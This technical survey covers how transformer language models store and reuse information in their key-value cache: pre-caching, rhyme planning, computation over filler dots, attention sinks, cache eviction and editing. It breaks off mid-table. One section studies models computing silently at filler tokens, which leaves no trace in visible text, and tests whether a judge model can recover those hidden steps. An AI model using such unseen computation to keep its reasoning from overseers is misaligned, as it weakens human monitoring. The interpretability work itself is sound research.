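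If a text begins "Marie Curie won the", recognising that it is about a scientist would be a breadcrumb, because this helps the model predict "Nobel" immediately and may help again twenty tokens later. Working out Curie's age at death, in case the text mentions it later, would be pre-caching.

### Training that ignores later tokens

Training lowers the sum of the prediction losses at all positions. The loss at position 9 depends partly on what the model computed at position 5, because attention at position 9 uses the keys and values from position 5. Ordinary training can therefore reinforce a computation at position 5 only because it lowers the loss at position 9.

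Myopic training blocks this signal. When position 9 reads an earlier position, the training procedure treats that position's residual vector as a constant. The weights that turn the vector into a key and a value can still adapt to what position 9 needs, but nothing rewards the model for putting extra information into the vector. A myopic model can learn to follow breadcrumbs but not to pre-cache, so the difference in loss measures how much pre-caching helps:

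myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. Computing sin(10x) at x's own position never improves the output there, but it means later positions don't have to compute ten sines at once. The models had two layers, enough to compute the sines in the first and add them in the second.

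| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic model's loss | Ordinary model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. In the ordinary models, a probe could read sin(10x) at x's own position after the first layer. This was true even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later position will use a given sine. Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task rewards it.

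### How much does ordinary text reward it?

Wu and colleagues then trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, while reading earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. Breadcrumbs alone thus provide about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. The third row shows that helping later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss at the present token by only 0.02. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage but fell behind as the text grew longer. Since the training passages were only 64 tokens long, the experiment may understate the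 value of pre-caching in long documents.

In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. This evidence is less direct because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before the myopic training began. Part of the gap could reflect the difficulty of unlearning behavior that the larger models relied on more.

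Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Their method also stops the key and value weights from learning from later positions, which may explain some of the difference from the GPT-2 result. Probes for grammatical features such as part of speech did about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching seems to help with something other than simple syntax.

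### A third reason for useless information

A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions may also run at others where it has no use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Because of it, information that doesn't help predict the next token isn't necessarily pre-cached.

They measured all three influences in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models keep track of the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the 95% confidence interval for the influence of next-move prediction included zero (−4.69 to 2.74). The intervals for pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were above zero, so both helped the model learn those squares. Circuit sharing probably contributed more.

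Retraining a large model to measure these influences would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one at a single position, and compared the effects on the model's predictions:

Q = total change in all later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests that a feature arises more from pre-caching than from predicting the next token, and a low Q suggests the reverse. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes.

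Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the vector at one position. At every distance tested, the map relied less on high-Q features than on low-Q features. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because the map should rely mainly on high-Q features if pre-caching makes these predictions possible.

The result weakens one argument for pre-caching, that models must be preparing for future tokens because those tokens can be read from their vectors. It doesn't show that pre-caching is rare, because a stored result can help a later computation without resembling any upcoming word. The sines in the artificial task, for example, gave no information about the next input. A map that reaches five tokens ahead also doesn't test for plans that span a whole line.

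### Rhymes held at the line break

Rhyming couplets offer a test over a longer distance, since the first line determines the sound that must end the second. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal features representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The planned word had therefore shaped the middle of the line as well as its end. Its influence could reach those later words only through the line break's keys and values or through words it had already affected. The evidence came from a small number of examples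 in one closed model.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In four couplets examined closely in Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of the effect on the words leading up to the rhyme.

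In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information present at the line break with the information the model uses. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. On general text, a similar probe did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

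In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads do most of the copying of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, around layer 30. Changing only what these heads copied from the last word redirected the rhyme in 57% of the lines, close to the 63% from replacing the whole vector. These figures come from five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. The experiment measures only the sound of the rhyme, so the line break could hold "rhymes with night" without the model having chosen a word.

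### Is a stored rhyme a plan?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a plan must both cause the planned word to appear and shape the words before it so that the planned word fits. In Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they found the first effect but little of the second. The rhyme has little influence on how the model starts the second line of a couplet. Near the end of that line, the model attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the rhyming sound, which is closer to looking something up than to following a plan.

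To test the second requirement, the researchers steered the model towards a new rhyme and let it write a line. They then removed the last word and asked the steered model to supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the steered line as after the original one, so the wording of the steered line had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely.

Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because they used a different test. They deleted the whole first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line's wording must have pointed towards it. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line remained visible, and the model could get the new rhyme from there regardless of the second line's wording. That could have hidden a small effect of the wording.

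Planning over a short distance is better established. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing the larger model's features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. The planned noun helps to predict the very next token, so this isn't pre-caching as Wu and colleagues define it. A planned rhyme also falls outside their definition once it starts to affect the wording of the line.

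### Computing over meaningless tokens

Filler tokens make it easier to distinguish computation for the next token from computation for later ones. If a prompt contains a row of dots between the question and the answer, the token after most dots is another dot, so any arithmetic done at those positions can help only with later tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

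| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two remembered facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in a remembered name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received easier equations. As filler, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect isn't universal.

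The filler relays information from the question to the answer position. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%. The answer position gave 13% of its attention to the filler when it was 10 dots long and 18% when it was 100. The dots attended to the question and to one another.

Brauer and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the vectors at the dots, a method known as the logit lens, to see which tokens they most resembled. When the question was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6), for example, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model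 had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

### Transplanting the filler's cache entries

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these entries by copying the keys and values of the filler tokens from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) on DeepSeek V3. The first test used 500 pairs of prompts that added the same number to different facts. The table shows where the donor's answer ranked among the recipient's possible next tokens, and how often the recipient gave that answer.

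| What differs between the prompts | Number of dots | Rank before → after | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one remembered fact | 100 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| A value computed from the equations | 100 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| The first of two facts | 50 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
| The second of two facts | 50 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

A rank of 11 means that ten other tokens still score higher. The transplant moved the donor's answer near the top of the ranking, but usually not to first place. Even the starting rank of 96 is high in a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, probably because any plausible number ranks well when the question asks for a number. Ranks also aren't probabilities, so the 11th token could still be very unlikely.

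The answer position could still read the recipient's own question directly. The filler therefore supplies part of the evidence for the answer, and the recipient's other entries can outweigh it. Some donors had also answered their own question wrong, so their filler may not have held the right value. When the donor was right and the recipient wrong, the share of outright swaps rose from 13% to 22%.

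In the equations test, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, but only 6.4% of all cases ended with the donor's answer. The transplant therefore disrupted the recipient's calculation far more often than it replaced the result. But the donor's answer also rose by more than 200 places, which disruption alone wouldn't cause.

In the transplants with two facts, the effect depended on which positions Brauer and colleagues copied. For the first fact, they copied only the 12 filler positions where the logit lens could often read its value. This improved the donor answer's rank by 65 places, compared with 70 when they copied all 53. Copying the other 41 positions improved it by 12 places and never produced a swap. For the second fact, copying 16 positions gave 85% of the full effect.

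These entries also work differently from those that Wu and Shomali found to act mainly as addresses. An address can only direct the model to something in the recipient's text, and the donor's fact wasn't there, so the filler must have supplied content of its own, either the number or the name of the thing it belongs to.

### How much can an observer read?

Such hidden steps leave no trace in the visible text, so Brauer and colleagues tried to recover them without knowing the question. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracted the average over many prompts. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, the judge, and asked it what the first model had been computing. With the better of two judges, the top two guesses included the correct intermediate value, or both values for problems with two, in 82–94% of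 cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the top two tokens contained the answer in 35–85% of cases.

The judge evidently often worked out a number from an element's name, because removing all words from the list lowered its success on DeepSeek V3's sums of two atomic numbers from 82% to 36%. The equations involve no names, and their intermediate value was in the top two tokens 82% of the time without a judge, so they are the best evidence that intermediate numbers themselves are readable at the filler. All these rates apply only to questions the models answered correctly. The method reads the residual stream, so only the transplants show that the content passes through the cache.

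### Why would a model compute anything at a dot?

Pre-caching is one possible reason. Wu and colleagues trained small models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. Longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate but lowered the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model had apparently learned to use the zeros as working space.

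However, those models were trained on padded problems, whereas DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no special training with filler. Circuit sharing may explain their behaviour better. The weights that compute an answer at the answer position also run at every dot, and the model can attend to the question from each dot. A comparison by Brauer and colleagues fits this account. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 solved the equations step by step through its layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the steps appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

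## Which entries are needed over a long context?

A direct test of whether a model needs a cache entry is to delete it and see what changes. Engineers routinely delete entries to save memory, which is called eviction. Their results show that a model can depend heavily on entries that contain almost nothing.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache that held only 1,024 entries.

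| Entries kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model is useless without the first four entries, but entries for line breaks work almost as well in their place, so the model doesn't need the content of the original tokens. Removing the first entries harmed other models less. For example, keeping only the latest 2,048 entries raised Falcon-7B's perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9.

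### Why softmax needs somewhere to put unused weight

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, but it can put unused weight on an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time it attends to the start token, which is placed before the text and has the smallest value vector of any token.

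*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model needs an attention sink for a task in which it must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, a model can solve the same task without a sink.

The identity for groups of entries also gives the effect of deleting a single one. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states it for an entry with weight a and value v, in a head whose output was o:

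new output = (o − a·v) / (1 − a)

Subtracting o gives the change:

change = a / (1 − a) · (o − v)

Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero. Deleting it multiplies the head's output by 1 / 0.2 = 5. The head loses no information, but it now adds a vector five times too long to the residual stream, and many other heads are similarly affected. By the same formula, a deletion is harmless when the entry's weight is tiny or its value is close to the head's output.

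Some sinks do carry content. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. Setting the value of a "do nothing" sink to zero had little effect, while removing the attention to it was disruptive. A "broadcast" sink had a value of ordinary size and added the same vector at many positions. The two kinds look alike on an attention map. A separate test would be needed to show whether language models have the same two kinds.

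### How the first position becomes the sink

The first position differs from all others because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of this in Llama models. Later positions average many different values, which partly cancel out, so the first position's attention output is longer and points in a more consistent direction. Feed-forward networks amplify this difference, and after two layers the first position holds a very long vector that points the same way regardless of the text. Heads in later layers can then learn to detect this vector.

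Llama-3.1-8B hardly depends on its start token. When Peng and colleagues removed the token, the share of heads from the third layer onward that gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention stayed at about 95%. In a Mistral model, the share across all layers fell from 87% to 2%, and loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which hides the first position from later tokens during training. The test texts had at most 64 tokens, so the result doesn't show how either model would perform without a start token in a long document.

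GPT-2's sink forms differently. The model adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding, and its queries include a constant term. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average attention weight of 0.56 on the first position. Erasing the start token's embedding did not change this weight. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's lowered it to 0.02, and removing the constant term from the queries lowered it to 0.25. Other architectures form sinks despite lacking at least one of these components, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

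### Do sinks prevent over-mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow the mixing of information between positions, in addition to absorbing attention that a head doesn't need. After many layers of attention, this mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful. When a head attends to a sink whose value vector is near zero, it adds almost nothing to the current position's vector.

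To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start token was missing. They also predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and found both. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models formed almost no sinks when trained on contexts of 128 tokens, but did form them when trained on longer contexts.

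But causes other than over-mixing could also produce the predicted results. Larger models may have more specialised heads that are idle most of the time, and a longer context contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any one head. Removing the start token from a model trained with it also gives the model input unlike what it was trained on, which could by itself make its vectors less stable.

Training determines how much a model depends on a particular sink. One small model was trained with the start token always first, and removing that token raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without that fixed token formed a sink at whatever token came first, and its loss was about 2.70 with or without a start token.

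### Predicting which entries later tokens will need

Eviction methods delete entries before anyone knows what the model will be asked. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes two common rules. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the most recent queries attend to, along with their neighbours. Nearly all later methods also protect the sink and the latest tokens. All of these methods leave the entries they keep unchanged, unlike methods that train a small cache to replace a document.

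Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, try to predict future attention instead. They assume that future queries follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ and covariance Σ estimated from recent text. The expected value of exp(s) for a key k is then

exp(μ·k / √d + kᵀΣk / 2d)

The first term is larger for keys that match a typical query. The second is larger for keys that lie in directions where queries vary a lot, since an unusual query may match them. The method converts these numbers into weights and multiplies each by the length of the entry's value vector.

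On Qwen3-8B, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, removing half the entries with Expected Attention lowered the score on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, from 95.3 to 94.7. Removing half with SnapKV lowered it to 55.7. This test put SnapKV at a disadvantage, because SnapKV works best when it can use the question, and here the entries were removed before the question was available. With 90% of entries removed, Expected Attention scored 65.4 and SnapKV 19.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, also with 90% removed, SnapKV scored higher, at 43.4 compared with 30.6 for Expected Attention.

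Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, also count indirect attention. An entry scores highly if it receives attention from tokens that themselves receive attention. The intermediate entries are already in the cache and no longer depend on their source, but indirect attention can still help predict which entries will receive attention later. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted this better than direct attention did.

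Removing half the entries by this method raised the average LongBench score of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.4 to 47.5 and that of Qwen3-8B from 47.3 to 48.9, but lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 49.8 to 47.5. Many entries are therefore unnecessary for these tasks, and some may hurt performance. When 90% of entries were removed, all three models scored between 35 and 38.

### Why low attention doesn't prove an entry useless

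Past attention shows only which entries earlier queries used. *AvoKV-E* (2026) examined 892 entries from five traces of a reasoning model solving mathematics problems. Removing entries with high attention did damage, as expected, but so did removing one group of entries with less attention. The entries that went longest before later tokens read them were among those with low attention. A method that decides early which entries to keep will therefore treat some as useless when the model hasn't needed them yet.

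According to *Make Each Token Count* (2026), many entries are useful only during one phase of generation, while attention sinks and delimiters stay useful for much longer.

Attention weights are also a poor guide to the size of the error. *MomentKV* (2026) reports that when H2O kept 128 entries, the evicted ones would have received less than 8% of the attention on average. Yet the error in the heads' output averaged more than 20%, because the evicted values pointed in directions that the remaining ones didn't cover. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves that if a fixed rule chooses entries without using their values, the size of the error can't be determined from the remaining cache, because the missing values could have been anything.

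### At what point do answers fail?

A model can answer wrongly because an entry is missing or because it fails to read one that is still in the cache, and benchmark averages don't distinguish between these causes. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, designed tasks to tell them apart. They tested five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on artificial passages, from 32-word biographies to stories of up to about 1,300 words. They removed 10–90% of the entries, ranked by Expected Attention, and in most tests the model received the question only after the removal.

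The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models kept an F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) above 90 on the biographies until about 40% of the entries had been removed. The models failed sooner on questions that linked several facts, although they scored only 27–32 on these even with the full cache. The rate of invented answers rose sharply in all five models at around 90% removal.

To explain the rise, the researchers measured how much of the answer had disappeared from every head:

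global eviction ratio = answer tokens that no head kept / all answer tokens

This ratio correlated strongly with the rate of invented answers. A simple example shows why the loss can be sudden. If eight heads can each supply an answer token, and each keeps it independently with probability p, the chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99.6% when p is 0.5, 90% when p is 0.25 and 57% when p is 0.1. Real heads don't keep tokens independently, but the example shows how a token can usually remain available until few copies are left.

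Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call the rise a phase transition. But the formula gives a smooth curve, and 90% was the highest level they tested, so it isn't clear from the data whether there is a true threshold or a decline that keeps getting steeper.

They also found wrong answers where the relevant entries had survived in at least one head. They suggest that too many heads had concentrated on the same tokens and couldn't redirect their attention, a state they call rigidity. They base this on comparing attention patterns, without intervening to change them. A simpler possibility is that, because only a few heads are retrieval heads, an entry may survive only in heads that would never have copied it. Restoring the entry in selected heads would test this.

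Probes often succeeded even when the model answered wrongly, but this is limited evidence for lost routes because the probes predicted only the type of answer, such as a person or a location. A model can represent that a question asks for a person after losing the person's name. Lost entries are therefore the best-supported cause of failure at 90%, and lost routes plausibly also contribute at lower levels.

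The argument that eviction forces a failure also depends on the assumption that the model hasn't already copied the answer into entries that remain. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues infer from the correlation that such copying is limited.

### Information that outlives its source

Cache entries can hold information copied from earlier tokens. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a test in which a prompt gave the user's name before a passage of text. The experimenters kept only the passage's cache entries and asked the model for the name. The model answered correctly for 35 of 100 names.

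In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) measured how long such information lasts. They ran five models with a rolling cache of 512 entries, which drops the oldest entry as each new one arrives. The prompt contained a secret code, then irrelevant text, then a request for the code. They compared the scores of four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

The offset in the table is the distance from the code to the start of the last 512 tokens. At offsets of 2 or more, the final token cannot attend to the code's entry. In the last column, the prompt first identified the marker that would precede the code, then included at least 512 tokens of filler before the code.

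| Model | Offset 2 | Offset 10, longer wording | Offsets 32–256, distant announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | near chance | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | near chance | near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 56% | near chance |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 89% | 40% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 63% |

When the models instead processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, accuracy was close to chance once the code had left that window, compared with nearly perfect when the whole text was available. So the retained entries must have carried the information.

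The first two columns are weaker evidence of lasting storage than they look. The final question is about ten tokens long, so at an offset of 2 the model processed most of it while the code was still in the cache. The model could have retrieved the code while processing those tokens and passed it to the last token. At offsets of 32 or more, the code had left the cache before the question began, so entries for the filler must have held it. When the announcement came less than 512 tokens before the code, Glimmer still averaged 95% at these offsets and Mistral averaged 54%.

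Even there, the information may not have travelled far, because at an offset of 256, about half of the remaining entries came from tokens that could attend to the code directly. The distant announcement is a harder test, because the model had to pass that information through other entries just to get it to the code.

Mistral and Glimmer both have sliding-window layers in their published designs, so they may have learned to pass information forward during training. But the models differ in many other ways. A rolling cache also evicts the attention sink, which could hurt some models more than others. Losing the sink can't explain the sudden drop at an offset of 2, because the start of the prompt had already been evicted at an offset of 1, where all five models scored 100%. It might contribute to the decline over longer distances, and repeating the test with the first four entries kept in the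 cache would show how much.

In principle, each layer can extend the reach back by another 511 tokens, so a model with 32 layers could reach back 32 × 511 = 16,352 tokens. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the practical reach grows much more slowly with depth. In DeLise and Cromelin's longest prompts, about 1,800 tokens separated the announcement from the answer.

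### Keeping every entry

Nadali and colleagues tested KV-Fold, their chunk-by-chunk method, on much longer texts, but it evicts nothing. They hid sentences such as "The magic number for obsidian is" followed by five digits in texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B retrieved the number in all 152 trials reported, even after processing as many as 511 more chunks. A later comparison added one failure at the greatest distance, where 14 of 15 trials then succeeded. Because the number's own entries always stayed in the cache, these results show that old entries remain readable but don't show that their content has spread to other entries.

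In that comparison, Llama-3.1-8B also read 128,000 tokens while keeping only the first four entries and the latest 1,020.

| | Full cache | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 2.46 | 2.66 |
| Number found, 1 chunk back | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Number found, 31 chunks back | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Number found, 511 chunks back | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Discarding more than 99% of the cache raised the average loss by only 0.2, because recent text is enough to predict most words. However, the model could no longer retrieve numbers planted far back in the text. Rounding the stored values did less harm. With 8 bits per value, the model still found the planted number in 13 of 14 trials at the greatest distance, and with 4 bits it did so in 24 of 33. Variants that removed entries based on attention or gradually weakened old ones lost the planted facts.

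The secret codes survived eviction in some models while these numbers did not, but the tests differ in more than distance. DeLise and Cromelin's prompts said in advance that the code mattered, and the model only had to favour one of four answers. Nothing marked the magic number as important until the question, and the model had to reproduce all five digits. A fairer comparison would use the same models and announce the number in advance. It could also ask for a decision based on the number, since a stored conclusion might remain in the cache after the digits it was based on are gone.

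## Can stored facts be changed, erased or moved?

Correcting a fact in the cache may leave stored conclusions based on it unchanged. The safe remedy is to recompute every later entry, but that can mean processing thousands of tokens again because a few have changed. According to *Callo* (2026), this recomputation discourages the editing of earlier text in agent systems, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. Removing redundant text could cut these systems' input by 40–60% without lowering the share of tasks they solve. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change, erase or move cached content with less computation.

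### Changing a field

The edit that takes the least compute refreshes only the field's entries. It fails on policy questions because the later entries still hold the conclusion the model computed from the old value. Li compared several remedies on eight such tasks with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Share of prompt recomputed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cache | 0% | 0.00 |
| Refresh the field only | 0.6% | 0.00 |
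| Recompute the tokens whose entries changed most | 14.5% | 0.13 |
| Append a correction | 12.0% | 1.00 |
| Refresh the field and append a correction | 12.6% | 1.00 |
| Put the field at the end of the prompt | 5.2% | 1.00 |
| Recompute everything | 100% | 1.00 |

Putting the field at the end works because little text follows it, but developers must know in advance which fields may change. Recomputing only what comes after the field also gives the right decision every time, though it saves little computation when the field is near the start.

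Recomputing only a few chosen tokens is less reliable. CacheBlend, the method in the third row, picks the tokens whose keys and values changed most, but Li argues that these aren't the ones that hold the conclusion. Li also tried recomputing the field and the later tokens with the largest measured effect on the decision. About four such tokens were enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64.

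Mao and colleagues found that a simpler rule, recomputing the edited text and the 32 tokens immediately after it, worked much better on their two-step questions. In these questions, an edited fact determines which line of a later table gives the answer. The rule recovered 0.94–1.01 of the change on three models, while other ways of choosing 32 tokens recovered at most 0.53. In an unbroken block, each recomputed token can pass the new fact to the next, whereas a token recomputed alone can draw only on outdated neighbours.

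The block has to reach the text that depends on the edit. In these prompts, that text usually ended 24–28 tokens after the edit on Llama and Qwen, and recovery jumped once the block covered it. When the table was at least 250 tokens away, recovery fell to 0.01–0.09. Within its range, the repair takes about a fifteenth as long as full recomputation on a context of 5,000 tokens.

### Appending a correction

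An appended correction instead leaves the old conclusion in the cache and adds new entries that can outweigh it. In one prompt, Li added a line stating that the account role had just changed and that this overrode any earlier value. Stating the new value alone worked about as well. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate worked less well, lowering the probability of the correct action from about 1.0 to 0.81.

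Corrections can also accumulate without obvious harm. Li changed a clearance level on each of 28 turns and appended a correction every time. On three models, the next-token scores stayed close to those from full recomputation, and the match did not worsen over the conversation. The decisions matched those from full recomputation 79–99% of the time. Many were close calls, so a small difference in scores could change the result.

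Appending a correction leaves the earlier text unchanged, so ordinary caching continues to work. On a test server with a shared prompt of about 8,000 tokens, 98.5% of cache lookups succeeded with appended corrections, compared with 1.0% when the new value replaced the old one in the prompt. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, also found that an explicit update overrode a value carried by later entries in all 96 tests. But a correction alone is not always enough. In a customer-service test with a real shop policy, one long prompt with a buried field also needed that field refreshed.

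### Why reasoning rescues the cheap edit

Refreshing only the field works if the model reasons before it answers. On Qwen3-8B, the share of correct decisions was 1.00 with a chain of thought and 0.00 without one. The model computes the reasoning tokens after the edit, so it can work out the conclusion again from the refreshed field.

The results depend on the model. In tests with a stored profile of facts about a user, accuracy with the low-compute edit was 0.92 on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.99 on Qwen3-4B and 1.00 on Qwen3-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B, appending a correction was more reliable than the edit.

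Li counts only the work of changing the cache when describing the field-only edit as nearly free. In Li's worked example, the model wrote 677 more tokens of reasoning after the edit than after full recomputation. Each extra token took a decoding step, whereas recomputing the whole prompt takes one parallel pass. If that example is typical, the edit could be slower overall than the recomputation it avoids.

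### Why not edit the weights?

Editing a model's weights can also change its decision. Li tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with ROME, which makes a small targeted change to one weight matrix, and with LoRA fine-tuning. The task was to refuse to cancel an order whose status had changed from "pending" to "shipped".

| Method | Time per edit | Other pending orders wrongly refused | Unrelated decisions changed |
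|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the field and append a correction | 0.114 s | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 5.6 s, plus 11.6 s of preparation | 100% | 50% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 3.1 s | 100% | 50% |

Both weight edits produced the right decision for the shipped order, but they affected every other request to the same model. The third column covers eight orders that were still pending, and the fourth covers ten unrelated decisions. LoRA's result in the third column is less surprising given that Li fine-tuned the model on the outdated prompt, which still gave the status as pending, so the training taught the model to refuse pending orders. The comparison shows that a fact about one order shouldn't be stored in shared weights, but it doesn't test weight editing on facts that should change for everyone.

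### What an update can destroy

Part of an old record may still be needed after an update. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, give the example of a duration recorded as 12 hours and later updated to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the first record removes the word "hours" along with the outdated number. In 60 cases like this, hiding the whole record made all eight models favour the new number more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers because they omitted the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing. When the researchers hid only the old number, every model answered all 60 correctly.

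Another experiment separated the content of later entries from their positions. Zhou and colleagues used 600 histories in which a later update replaced one link in a chain of facts, such as who created a character and which company that person works for. They asked about both the current facts and the earlier ones, after each of three operations:

- Hide: block attention to the replaced record and leave everything else alone.
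- Rebuild: recompute the later entries with that record hidden, at their original positions.
- Close the gap: delete the record's entries and shift the later ones to new positions without changing their content.

| Model | Question about | Hide | Rebuild | Close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the present | 86.3% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
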